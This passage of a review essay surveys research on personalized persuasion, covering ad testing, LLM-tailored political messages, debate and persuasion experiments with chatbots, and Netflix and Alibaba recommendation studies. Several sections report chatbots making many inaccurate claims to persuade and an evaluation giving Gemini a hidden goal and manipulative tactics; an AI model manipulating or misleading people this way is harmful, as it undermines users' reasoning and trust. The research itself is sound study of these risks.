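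In the first section's model of shared and private appeal, a gain as large as 70% would require the predictable part of private appeal to vary about 1.4 times as much as shared appeal does. That is plausible for a partisan policy, where an ad that wins over Democrats may annoy Republicans. Party affiliation might then capture most of what is predictable about a person's reaction, which would explain why three more traits added nothing.

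Another possible reason is a shortage of data. Suppose a campaign tests ten ads on 11,500 people, so that 1,150 people see each one. Four traits with two values each split each ad's viewers into 16 groups of about 72. If opinions within a group have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, the estimated difference between two ads in that group will typically be off by about five points, more than the total effect of most ads. A machine-learning model can pool similar groups, but it can't detect differences too small to distinguish from noise. Rand pointed out that a company selling goods on Facebook learns whether each person bought them and can keep improving its targeting, while a campaign rarely gets reliable information about what a voter thinks or how she voted.

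There is some evidence of finer differences. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) took an earlier experiment that had divided people only by party and reanalysed it using every trait the experiment had measured. Targeted climate messages worked far better than average on some groups and backfired on others. But searching through many possible groups will turn up some large effects by chance, so a campaign would need to test its targeting on new people, as Tappin's team did, before relying on it.

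### Testing ads and broadcasting the winner

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, measured what a campaign can gain without any targeting. They analysed 617 video ads for candidates, which Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on about half a million respondents through a platform called Swayable during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The archive includes every such test, so campaigns couldn't leave out their failures. Respondents watched either a campaign ad or a public service announcement, for example about texting while driving, and most then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

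In 2018, the average ad raised this measure by 2.3 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the ads' true effects, after allowing for sampling error, was 1.5 points. The corresponding figures were 1.2 and 0.5 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 and 0.3 points in the 2020 presidential race. The differences between ads are therefore small in absolute terms but large compared with the average effect.

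These figures give a rough estimate of the value of testing. The best of five ads is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean. A presidential campaign that could identify it with certainty would gain 0.35 points over an average ad, or 44%. In the 2018 races the gain would be 1.7 points, or 76%. That percentage is about the same as Tappin's team got from targeting, although they compared their targeted ad with one that had already won a test, not with an average ad.

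Real tests don't always identify the best ad. In the presidential experiments, about 700 people saw each ad. If their answers still had a standard deviation of 20 points after accounting for party and other traits, the standard error for each ad would be about 0.75 points, more than twice the true spread in the ads' effects. A campaign that picked the winner of such a test would gain only about 0.13 of the possible 0.35 points, or about 0.29 with 10,000 viewers per ad. Learning which ad works best for each of ten groups takes roughly ten times as much data as learning which works best overall.

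Campaigns can't avoid the expense of testing ads by relying on theory. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether ads did better when they were negative, conveyed new facts, provoked anger or enthusiasm, or used testimonials. None of these features predicted much, and those associated with success in 2018 were not in 2020. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that campaigners guess badly partly because staff who are young, cosmopolitan and highly political mistake what persuades them for what persuades swing voters. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, the best strategy was often to spend over 10% of the media budget on testing. However, they measured opinions immediately after a single viewing and expected much smaller effects in the field.

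### Messages written by language models

Tappin's team had to choose among finished videos, but a language model can write a new message for every reader at almost no cost. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether this makes personalization more valuable. In July 2023 they connected GPT-4, then the most capable public model, to an online survey of 8,587 Americans. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. Most then read an argument for one of four policy positions, about 200 words long, that GPT-4 had just written.

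For the tailored messages, the researchers gave GPT-4 one to nine of the reader's traits and told it to use them to choose its arguments, tone and style without mentioning them. For the generic messages, they asked it to persuade "a person". They also generated falsely tailored messages, based on traits the reader didn't have. A control group read nothing. The table gives the rise in support over the control group, in percentage points.

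| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy (messages argued against stronger rights) | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could easily be chance. The generic messages did significantly better on China and NATO. Hardly anyone changed their views on renewable energy, which most participants already supported. Neither the number of traits given to GPT-4 nor the choice of traits made a detectable difference. Tailored messages did, however, change the views of readers aged 46 or over more than those of younger readers.

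The falsely tailored messages help explain this result. Going from a generic message to one written for the wrong person lowered persuasiveness by about three points on average, and replacing the wrong traits with the right ones recovered a little over half of that. The recovery is not statistically significant, so this breakdown is only suggestive. If it is right, GPT-4 made some use of the readers' traits, but asking it to write for a particular type of person made its arguments worse. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may have misjudged what different groups believe, or reduced each group to a stereotype that many of its members found off-putting. They also consider that the most persuasive argument for a policy may be much the same for everybody.

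Neither kind of message was tested before readers saw it. GPT-4 wrote only one draft of each, so search breadth was one. In the model from the first section, personalization multiplies the gain from searching, which is zero with a single candidate. Any benefit from personalization therefore had to come from GPT-4's ability to guess from a few demographic facts what would convince the reader.

Argyle and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Most of their AI-written messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither customized messages nor conversations with the AI (discussed in the next section) did better than a single generic message.

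Two other groups reached more favourable conclusions about tailoring. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon and colleagues (2024) matched political ads to readers' personalities, showed that generative AI could automate the process, and found small but consistent benefits across four studies. They estimated that for every 100,000 people who saw an ad, a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more than a typical match and 11,405 more than the worst match. In a follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit. Matz and colleagues (2024) also reported that people found messages more persuasive when ChatGPT had tailored them.

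### Why the results conflict

Simchon's participants rated how persuasive an ad was on a five-point scale, and the estimate counts someone as persuaded if her rating passes the midpoint. A rise from slightly below three to slightly above it adds to the total, even if the person's view of the policy hasn't changed. These ratings measure perceived persuasion, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts asked people whether they supported the policy. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that ratings of a message may overstate its real effect, because people give the answers they think are expected or judge a situation they are only imagining.

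In the GPT-4 experiment, readers could evidently sense that a message was meant for people like them without finding it more convincing. Those who read correctly tailored messages were 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read generic ones to say that their message would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves, but their own opinions moved no further.

The choice of comparison matters at least as much. On NATO, GPT-4's tailored messages scored 4.7 points higher than the mismatched ones but 2.8 points lower than the generic ones. A researcher who had tested only tailored and mismatched messages would have reported a clear success for personalization. Simchon's estimates also compare better matches with worse ones, so they may partly measure the harm done by a bad match. A mismatched message is a weak control because no sensible campaign would send one on purpose. The practical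 alternative to targeting is a good message for everyone.

Some field research uses an even less demanding comparison, between people who saw an ad and people who didn't. According to On Wisconsin's *How Ads Suppress Voter Turnout*, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that participants who saw vote-suppressing ads on Facebook were 1.9% less likely to vote than those who didn't. Voting is a much better outcome to measure than ratings, but this figure combines the effect of the message with the effect of targeting it. An untargeted version of the same ads might have deterred just as many of those who saw it. Averages can also hide effects. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect but affected subgroups differently.

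Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) covers a recent review of this research by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, and says that individualized messages generally do better than generic ones. That summary is hard to reconcile with the strongest comparisons on opinions. Teeny thinks age and sex are too broad to be of much use, and that values, beliefs and past behaviour would allow better tailoring, which may explain some of the discrepancy. None of the studies above tested messages tailored this way against a generic message that had already outperformed many others.

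### Donations and replies to abuse in 2026

Spending money is a better sign of persuasion than giving a high rating, even if the sums are tiny. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave participants in two experiments a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity appealed for money in a short social media post written by people or GPT-4.5. The posts were generic, tailored to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone with the opposite profile.

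In the first experiment, which analyzed data from 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic ones 11.1% and wrongly tailored ones 11.0%. The average donation was therefore about 23% higher with tailored posts than with generic ones, a difference of a quarter of a cent. Wrongly tailored posts raised about as much as generic ones this time, but still received fewer likes.

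The two experiments used the same AI-written posts but different human writers. The first used people with academic training in behavioural science, and the second used members of the public who wrote for readers like themselves and could win $10 for a successful post. The second group may have tailored their posts better, but the benefit of tailoring didn't differ significantly between human and AI posts, so chance is an equally good explanation. All six posts also appeared on one page and competed for the same ten cents, so the experiments show which charity got the money but not whether tailoring made anyone more generous.

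Ratings again differed from behaviour, this time in the opposite direction. In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's generic and tailored posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7, even though tailored posts as a whole raised more money. Ratings are therefore an unreliable guide to the effect of tailoring, since they can understate it as well as exaggerate it.

Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, gave a model much richer personal information than age or party. Counterspeech means challenging an abusive post with a reply instead of deleting it. The researchers used Llama 2, a 2023 model, to write replies to abuse in political communities on Reddit, and tried 36 combinations of training data and context. In some, the model received up to two earlier messages from the conversation,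 ten of the user's previous posts, or a summary of the user's writing style and topics.

Crowd workers found the replies more suitable and more persuasive when the model used the conversation and the user's history in a simple way. Several of the other strategies made the replies worse than generic ones. The raters were judging how well a reply might work on somebody else, so their ratings don't show whether it would change what the abusive user thinks or does. In an earlier field experiment that did measure behaviour, cited by Cima and colleagues, replies adapted to the hateful post increased toxicity, while a generic warning about consequences reduced later hateful posts.

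### What a single message leaves untested

Nearly all of these studies finished tailoring their messages before the reader reacted. A system that keeps sending messages could use her reactions to correct its guesses, and this can help a lot. Suppose a reader's reaction to one message on a theme, such as fairness or security, correlates at 0.2 with how well that theme really works on her. If private and shared appeal vary equally, choosing a theme based on one reaction to each improves on the best broadcast message by only 2%. The average of twenty reactions correlates at about 0.67, assuming the errors are independent, and the gain rises to 21%. But to learn this much about ten themes, the system would have to send her 200 messages.

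It would also need to observe whether each message changes her mind. If it records likes, it learns which messages she likes, and the donation and GPT-4 experiments both suggest that these can differ from the ones that persuade her. If it asks for her opinion after every message, she may tire of answering or start repeating herself. Repetition could also make the messages less persuasive, and Teeny warns that personalization can backfire once people find it invasive.

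A researcher could test such a system by pairing participants. One member of each pair would receive messages chosen according to her own reactions, and the other would receive the same messages in the same order, so both would see the same content but the system would have adapted it to only one of them. A month after the last message, the researcher would ask both for their opinions again and, to detect a preference shift, offer them a free choice, for instance among news articles or causes to support. The experiments on tailored political messages measured opinions, ratings or small donations within minutes of reading, and none included such a choice.

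## Chatbots that argue with one person at a time

A chatbot can tailor its arguments to a person in two ways. It can use a profile, meaning whatever the system knows about the person before the conversation starts, such as their age or political party. It can also use what the person says during the conversation, and it can ask what matters to them, whereas the writer of a letter or an advertisement has to guess. If a woman says she opposes a new housing estate because of the traffic, the chatbot can address traffic in its next reply, even if it knows nothing else about her.

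Most experiments vary only whether the chatbot is given a profile of the person. Either way, the chatbot reads and answers everything the person writes. The comparison therefore measures how much a profile helps a chatbot that is already adapting to the person's replies, but not how much the adapting helps.

### Debating GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) set up 600 online debates. Each of 900 participants debated either another participant or GPT-4 on one of 30 propositions about American politics and society, for example that students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random, so many people had to defend a view they didn't hold. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and took about ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before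 and after the debate.

In half of the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to choose arguments more likely to convince that person.

When GPT-4 had the profile, participants' odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human without it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 26% to 161%. When GPT-4 didn't have the profile, the odds were 22% higher than with a human, a difference that could easily be chance. Human debaters who received the profile did no better than those who didn't.

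The results don't establish that the profile made the difference. A survey of the field, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), concluded from the early results that it did and called personalization "crucial", but comparing each version of GPT-4 with humans doesn't test one version against the other. In the direct comparison, the odds were 49% higher with the profile, with an interval from 3% lower to 128% higher. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, with a *P* value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explained in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error and that the correct value is 0.07.

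The experiment is therefore consistent with the profile helping a lot or not at all. Its format was also unusual, because GPT-4 had to limit each contribution to one or two sentences. This left little room for evidence and may have made the choice of argument matter more than it would in an ordinary chat. In every condition except GPT-4 with the profile, participants also tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend, so some may have persuaded themselves.

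### What personalization adds to a persuasive chatbot

A much larger set of experiments found a clear but small benefit. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

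The researchers tried three ways of personalizing. The simplest was to put the person's initial rating and written explanation of it into the model's prompt. The second was fine-tuning, which here meant training the model further on conversations that had changed people's minds. About half of these conversations came with the participant's rating and explanation, plus nine other facts, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

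The third method used a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. In a random half of the conversations, the reward model also received the personal data.

Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any study. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalization increased the effect by about 5%, much less than other changes did.

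| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalization, average of three methods | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to argue from facts and evidence | 2.29 |
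| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The last row compares two versions of one model that are probably the same size, so the difference comes from the later stages of training, which OpenAI doesn't describe in detail. The instruction to use facts is the easiest change in the table to make, because anyone can type it. It was also more persuasive than more psychological strategies. Telling a model to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views at length before arguing, made it less persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

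Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with a static 200-word message written by the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, a difference of about three points in each case. Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage in the smaller experiments described in the previous section.

This comparison comes closest to measuring the value of adapting to replies, but a conversation also takes longer and contains more text. In these experiments, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, a chatbot would need about ten more claims than the static message to produce a three-point gap. Conversations contained 5.6 claims on average, so the amount of information probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Some models, however, made far more claims when told to use facts.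 A cleaner test would give the static group a text as long and as full of facts as a typical conversation.

### Beating champion debaters with more facts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the University of Oxford. The experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI was instructed to supply information in the political conversations, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

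The AI beat ordinary crowd workers by 8.2 points on a 100-point scale, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9, and the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 5.6. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had picked the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI beat them by 4.6 points. Later, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any moment in their past conversations, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

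The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Because this gave the AI an advantage, the researchers also tested it with replies held to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Under those limits, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

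The restricted AI and the coached debaters each moved opinions by nearly ten points. The restricted AI still responded to what each person had written, over as many turns as before, and debaters can respond to an opponent too. The unrestricted AI's lead over the debaters therefore seems to come from supplying more information, but responsiveness could still account for much of the effect that the AI and the debaters share.

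However, the restriction did more than remove information, because a limit of about 50 words also makes it harder to answer an objection fully. People rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it, but also about seven points lower on how well they felt understood.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade more. Each claim could persuade a little, or a long list could make the case look strong. More claims could also make a person more likely to encounter the one argument that convinces her. If so, a chatbot that presents 37 claims doesn't need to know enough about her to predict which one suits her best. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

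The claims don't need to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing when a partner had made things up. In the 2025 experiments, telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. But telling a model to invent facts didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making many claims rather than the reason they persuade.

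### Advice on budgets and shares

Two experiments in 2026 tested personalization in decisions closer to everyday chatbot use than political arguments are, and got opposite results.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that needed flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an AI assistant then argued that they had exaggerated those risks. The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, but for some participants it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. For some, it also used a warm tone, with greetings, praise and emojis.

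The plain assistant was the most persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell by about seven points less, out of 100, when the assistant added only personal analogies or only warmth. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. But the study was too small to reliably detect effects of this size, so the exact pattern may not hold up. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat, with no detectable difference between versions of the assistant.

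Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank the shares of three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and sensible investors could have ranked them in any order. An AI then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance. In one version, the AI matched its style to the participant's personality. In another, it connected each argument to the participant's circumstances and values, such as income, household or a preference for security.

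Matching the style did not reliably change participants' rankings, but using their circumstances raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and about doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking. The untailored AI also knew each participant's first ranking and the reasons for it, so this gain came on top of a fair amount of tailoring to the task. Participants noticed the personalization and said it had influenced them more, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable.

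One explanation for the conflict is that the two systems used personal facts differently. A hobby is irrelevant to the right budget for a flood barrier, and the analogies added about 21 words to each answer but no evidence. Income and household, however, do affect how much risk an investor should take. This fits Teeny's view that values are a better basis for tailoring than age or sex. Because these facts are relevant, part of the effect may also come from good advice. A person just reminded that she can't afford to lose her savings has a reason to change her ranking, whichever ranking the AI argued for. But the researchers chose the AI's target rankings without regard to the participant, so the AI could find a personal reason for any of them.

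Yazan and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies credited personalization with the effects of other things. They describe political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which the chatbot always tailored its answers to participants' stated preferences. A later analysis of three of these experiments ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group without personalized answers and found no significant difference.

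*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. The researchers define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in one condition, told it to use specific manipulative tactics. A control group read cards that were also slanted towards one option. Afterwards, participants could commit to an action and put money behind it.

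The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between subjects and countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. The slanted cards are a better control than no information, but the main comparison is between chatting and reading, so it doesn't isolate what a profile adds.

### From a small profile effect to a small risk

None of these systems resembled one built to persuade a particular person. The profiles contained little information, often just a few demographic facts, and the conversations lasted about ten minutes. Most importantly, the models had not been trained on data from the person they were talking to. The reward model in the 2025 experiments was trained on tens of thousands of conversations with other people, so it could predict a new person's private reactions only from how those people had reacted. A system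 that had tracked how someone's opinions changed over months might predict that person's reactions much better.

Yet thin profiles can't be the whole explanation. At every turn, the personalized reward model could use the participant's own account of why she held her view, but this still added less than a point. The reward model may have had little to choose from, because one model wrote all the candidate replies, following the same strategy. By the formula in the first section, writing 1,000 candidates for every reply instead of 12 would only roughly double the gain from choosing among them, and only if the reward model could still rank them accurately.

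Another reason is that the reward model without the personal data could still use the conversation so far, such as a participant's comments about traffic. When people explain themselves freely, a profile may mostly repeat what they have already said. Profiles could matter more when people say little, as in a short sales chat or a feed.

Persuasive chatbots may still be harmful even though profiles add only a small benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on the chatbot's design. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate. An organization could give a chatbot like this the same instructions for every user, much as a snack maker sells everyone the same crisps.

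The larger obstacle may be attention. The participants were paid, and few people may otherwise choose to spend ten minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot. Personalization might increase engagement by getting people to start such conversations and return to them. Rahman and colleagues asked participants whether they would come back to the AI with similar questions, and neither kind of personalization made a detectable difference to their answers. But questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what people do over weeks of use.

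### How long the changes last

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand provided early evidence that a chatbot can change minds for more than a day. They had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, and gave it each person's own reasons for believing it. According to Rahman and colleagues, belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted two months. Tailoring may have helped, because the AI could rebut the exact evidence a person found convincing, but the study can't show whether a standard rebuttal would have done as well. As Yazan and colleagues note, every conversation meant to change a belief was personalized.

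Political opinions seem to fade faster. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the study of expert persuaders, researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

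If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost none would be left after ten months. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, so a small part of the change may last much longer than the rest. However, the two studies used different participants and models, and the true value of the 1.9-point estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3.

The lasting changes were in opinion and may not have been changes in preference. Someone who becomes convinced that a flood budget is too high has changed her mind about a risk, but she wants to keep her house dry as much as before. Policy ratings combine such beliefs with values, so they can't show which changed. Factual arguments worked and appeals to moral values didn't, which suggests that the chatbots mainly changed what people thought was true. The share-ranking experiment may have come closer to changing what people wanted, since the AI could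 alter how someone weighed growth against safety. However, the researchers measured the ranking only right after the chat.

One follow-up did offer people a new choice. In the last of the four experiments against human experts, an AI and professional canvassers each tried to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave everyone another £1 and the same choice, with nobody arguing for the charity. The earlier conversations, whether with the AI or a canvasser, had no detectable effect on what people gave this time.

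## Recommendation from a fixed catalogue: Netflix viewers and simulated users

Most of the chatbots in the last section talked with each person for about ten minutes, whereas Netflix has been tailoring its home page to individual subscribers for about two decades and records what each of them watches. An American subscriber chooses from about 7,000 films and series, none of them made for her alone, and the algorithm decides only which ones to show her. Netflix's figures therefore indicate what personalization adds when nothing new is generated.

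### A model of what people watch

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of viewers' choices to 35 days of viewing by about two million American subscribers in early 2025. All six researchers worked for Netflix, one of them as a contractor. The model treats each day as a single choice, in which a viewer watches one title or nothing. A title's value to her on that day is

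*U* = *a* · *b* + *β* + *ε*.

Here *b* is a list of numbers that describes the title, and *a* is a list of the same length that describes the viewer's tastes. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products measures how well the title fits those tastes. The bonus *β* applies only if the home page recommends the title, and its size depends on the title and how prominently it is placed. The last term, *ε*, is random.

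The researchers estimated the numbers in *b* from people's choices, without deciding in advance what each one meant. The numbers for *Despicable Me 4* ended up close to those for *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* and far from those for adult dramas. A neural network recalculates a viewer's tastes, *a*, from the titles she has watched so far, giving some more weight than others. Watching a sports film yesterday can therefore raise the chance that she watches a sports series today.

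If *v* is a title's value without the chance term, the probability that she watches it is e^*v* divided by 1 plus the sum of e^*v* over all titles. The 1 represents watching nothing. If there are only two titles, with values of 0 and 1, she watches the first with a probability of 21%, the second with 58%, and nothing with 21%. Recommending the first title, with a bonus of 1, doubles the probability that she watches it to 42%. About 15 of those 21 extra percentage points come from the second title, and only 6 come from days when she would have watched nothing. A recommendation can therefore greatly increase the viewing of one title while adding much less to total viewing.

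*β* is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably have liked them anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues compared viewers who were similar by the algorithm's measures but saw different recommendations, partly because Netflix deliberately adds some randomness to learn from the results. They then checked the model against a separate experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, Netflix showed each group more of one kind of title, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of the rest. The model's predictions of what the groups would watch correlated at 0.86 with what they watched.

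### Replacing the personalized home page

The researchers used the model to estimate what would happen if Netflix filled the home page differently. One alternative was to show everyone the most popular titles. Another was matrix factorization, which learns short descriptions of viewers and titles from a grid of who watched what. Netflix was using this method about ten years earlier. Engagement here means the probability of watching anything on a given day. The concentration measure is the sum of every title's squared share of viewing, and it rises when fewer titles account for more of the viewing.

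| Home page | Engagement (current system = 100) | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Current system | 100 | – |
| Matrix factorization | 96 | +37.5% |
| Most popular titles for everyone | 88 | +42.5% |
| Random titles | 84 | −2.5% |

Matrix factorization also personalizes recommendations, so the 4% loss measures about a decade of progress in personalization. Giving up personalization causes the 12% loss, and matrix factorization would recover two thirds of it.

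These are calculations, and no subscriber saw the alternative pages. The researchers didn't tune their version of matrix factorization, so the 4% may be too high. They also assumed that people would trust poor recommendations as much as good ones, which would make all the losses too low. A list of the most popular titles may not be the best shared page, because those titles may appeal to many of the same people and viewers find some of them without help. A broadcaster with a hundred places to fill could choose a varied set, so that most viewers would find something they liked. The gain from personalization over the best possible shared page may therefore be smaller than the comparison with the most popular titles suggests.

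Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people are so much more likely to watch a title Netflix recommends to them than an average viewer is to watch it unprompted. They attributed 51.3% of the gap to selection, meaning that those people were already more likely to watch the title. They attributed 6.8% to exposure, the increase in the chance of watching that a recommendation produces for an average viewer, and 41.9% to targeting, the additional increase it produces for the viewers the algorithm picks.

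However, the model gives every viewer the same bonus for the same title in the same place. Because of how the formula turns value into probability, a bonus that raises one viewer's chance from 1% to 3% raises another's from 10% to 25%. The targeting figure therefore reflects differences in viewers' tastes and in what else is on the page, rather than any measured difference in how easily recommendations sway them. The experiment with eight groups tested the model's predictions for titles, so it can't show whether keen viewers respond this way.

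### Why titles of middling popularity gain most

Targeting helped moderately popular titles more than hits or obscure ones. A hit appeals to so many people that it matters little who gets the recommendation. A very obscure title has few potential fans, and they are hard to find. A sizeable minority of viewers would enjoy a moderately popular title but might never come across it.

The second Netflix study, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), tested this in an experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers that ran for 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start. The other received every improvement Netflix made during the experiment, none of which was meant to favour titles by popularity.

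Recommendations and viewing moved away from the top 5% of titles, mostly towards those between the 50th and 95th percentiles. The bottom half hardly changed. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model that, like the one in the first section, adds a title's shared appeal to its private appeal. When a system can't predict what someone wants, it recommends a hit. As its predictions from the same data improve, it can more often identify viewers who would prefer another title, but only if enough people have watched that title.

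That limit matters for generated content because a clip made for one person is as obscure as a title can be. Nobody else has watched it, so a system would have to predict its appeal from its contents. Zielnicki and colleagues tried something similar with a second version of their model, which described titles by their cast, genre and tags written by people. In the eight-group experiment, it explained 65% of the variation in where viewing went, compared with 73% for the version that learned from viewing, which needed data from about 600,000 users before it did better. A system can therefore predict a fair amount about a title without viewing data for it, at least if the title resembles existing ones and somebody has described it well.

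### Small gains from two months of improvements

In the 60-day experiment, the improved system increased the hours people watched by 0.37% and the number of days they watched anything by 0.21%. Hours rose more than days, so some of the gain came from longer viewing on the days people watched. The number of different titles per person rose by 1.2%.

Aridor and colleagues point out that 0.21% is about a twentieth of the 4% that separates the current system from matrix factorization. A 4% gain spread evenly over ten years would be only about 0.07% every two months. Perhaps progress has sped up, the model underestimates the older gains, or some improvements stop helping as others replace them. The experiment used random assignment, while the 4% depends on a model of choice.

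People also finished more titles and gave more thumbs-up ratings. But the share of titles they watched for at least half an hour fell slightly, as did the share they rated positively. The researchers think better recommendations led people to start some additional titles that they liked less. As in Hall's trial of ultra-processed food, people consumed more without liking the average item more.

About 80% of viewing on Netflix comes from recommendations, according to Aridor and colleagues, but that share appears to overstate how much demand the algorithm creates. By the earlier estimate, filling the home page with random titles would reduce engagement by only 16%, since people could still search for a title or continue a series they have started.

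### Why Alibaba's estimate is so much larger

USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) summarizes a field experiment by Tianshu Sun and colleagues that found a much larger effect at Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform. The home page algorithm used personal data, such as age, sex and past purchases, for half of about 500,000 customers, and only data about products and sellers for the other half. Without personal data, customers clicked on recommended products 75% less often, and the value of purchases fell by 81%.

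The results differ from Netflix's partly because the researchers measured different things. Netflix's 12% covers everything people watch, however they find it, while Alibaba's click rate covers only recommended products. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in what appears to be the same experiment with 555,800 customers, found that customers used the search box more when recommendations became less relevant, which partly made up for the loss. If the 81% refers to purchases that began on the home page, as the design suggests, customers' total spending fell by less.

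Clicks on a particular product are also rare, whereas watching something in the evening is common. Under the formula in Netflix's model, an increase of 0.5 in value raises a probability from 1% to 1.6%, a gain of 64%, or from 80% to 87%, a gain of 9%. Two systems could improve the match between people and items equally and still report very different percentage gains.

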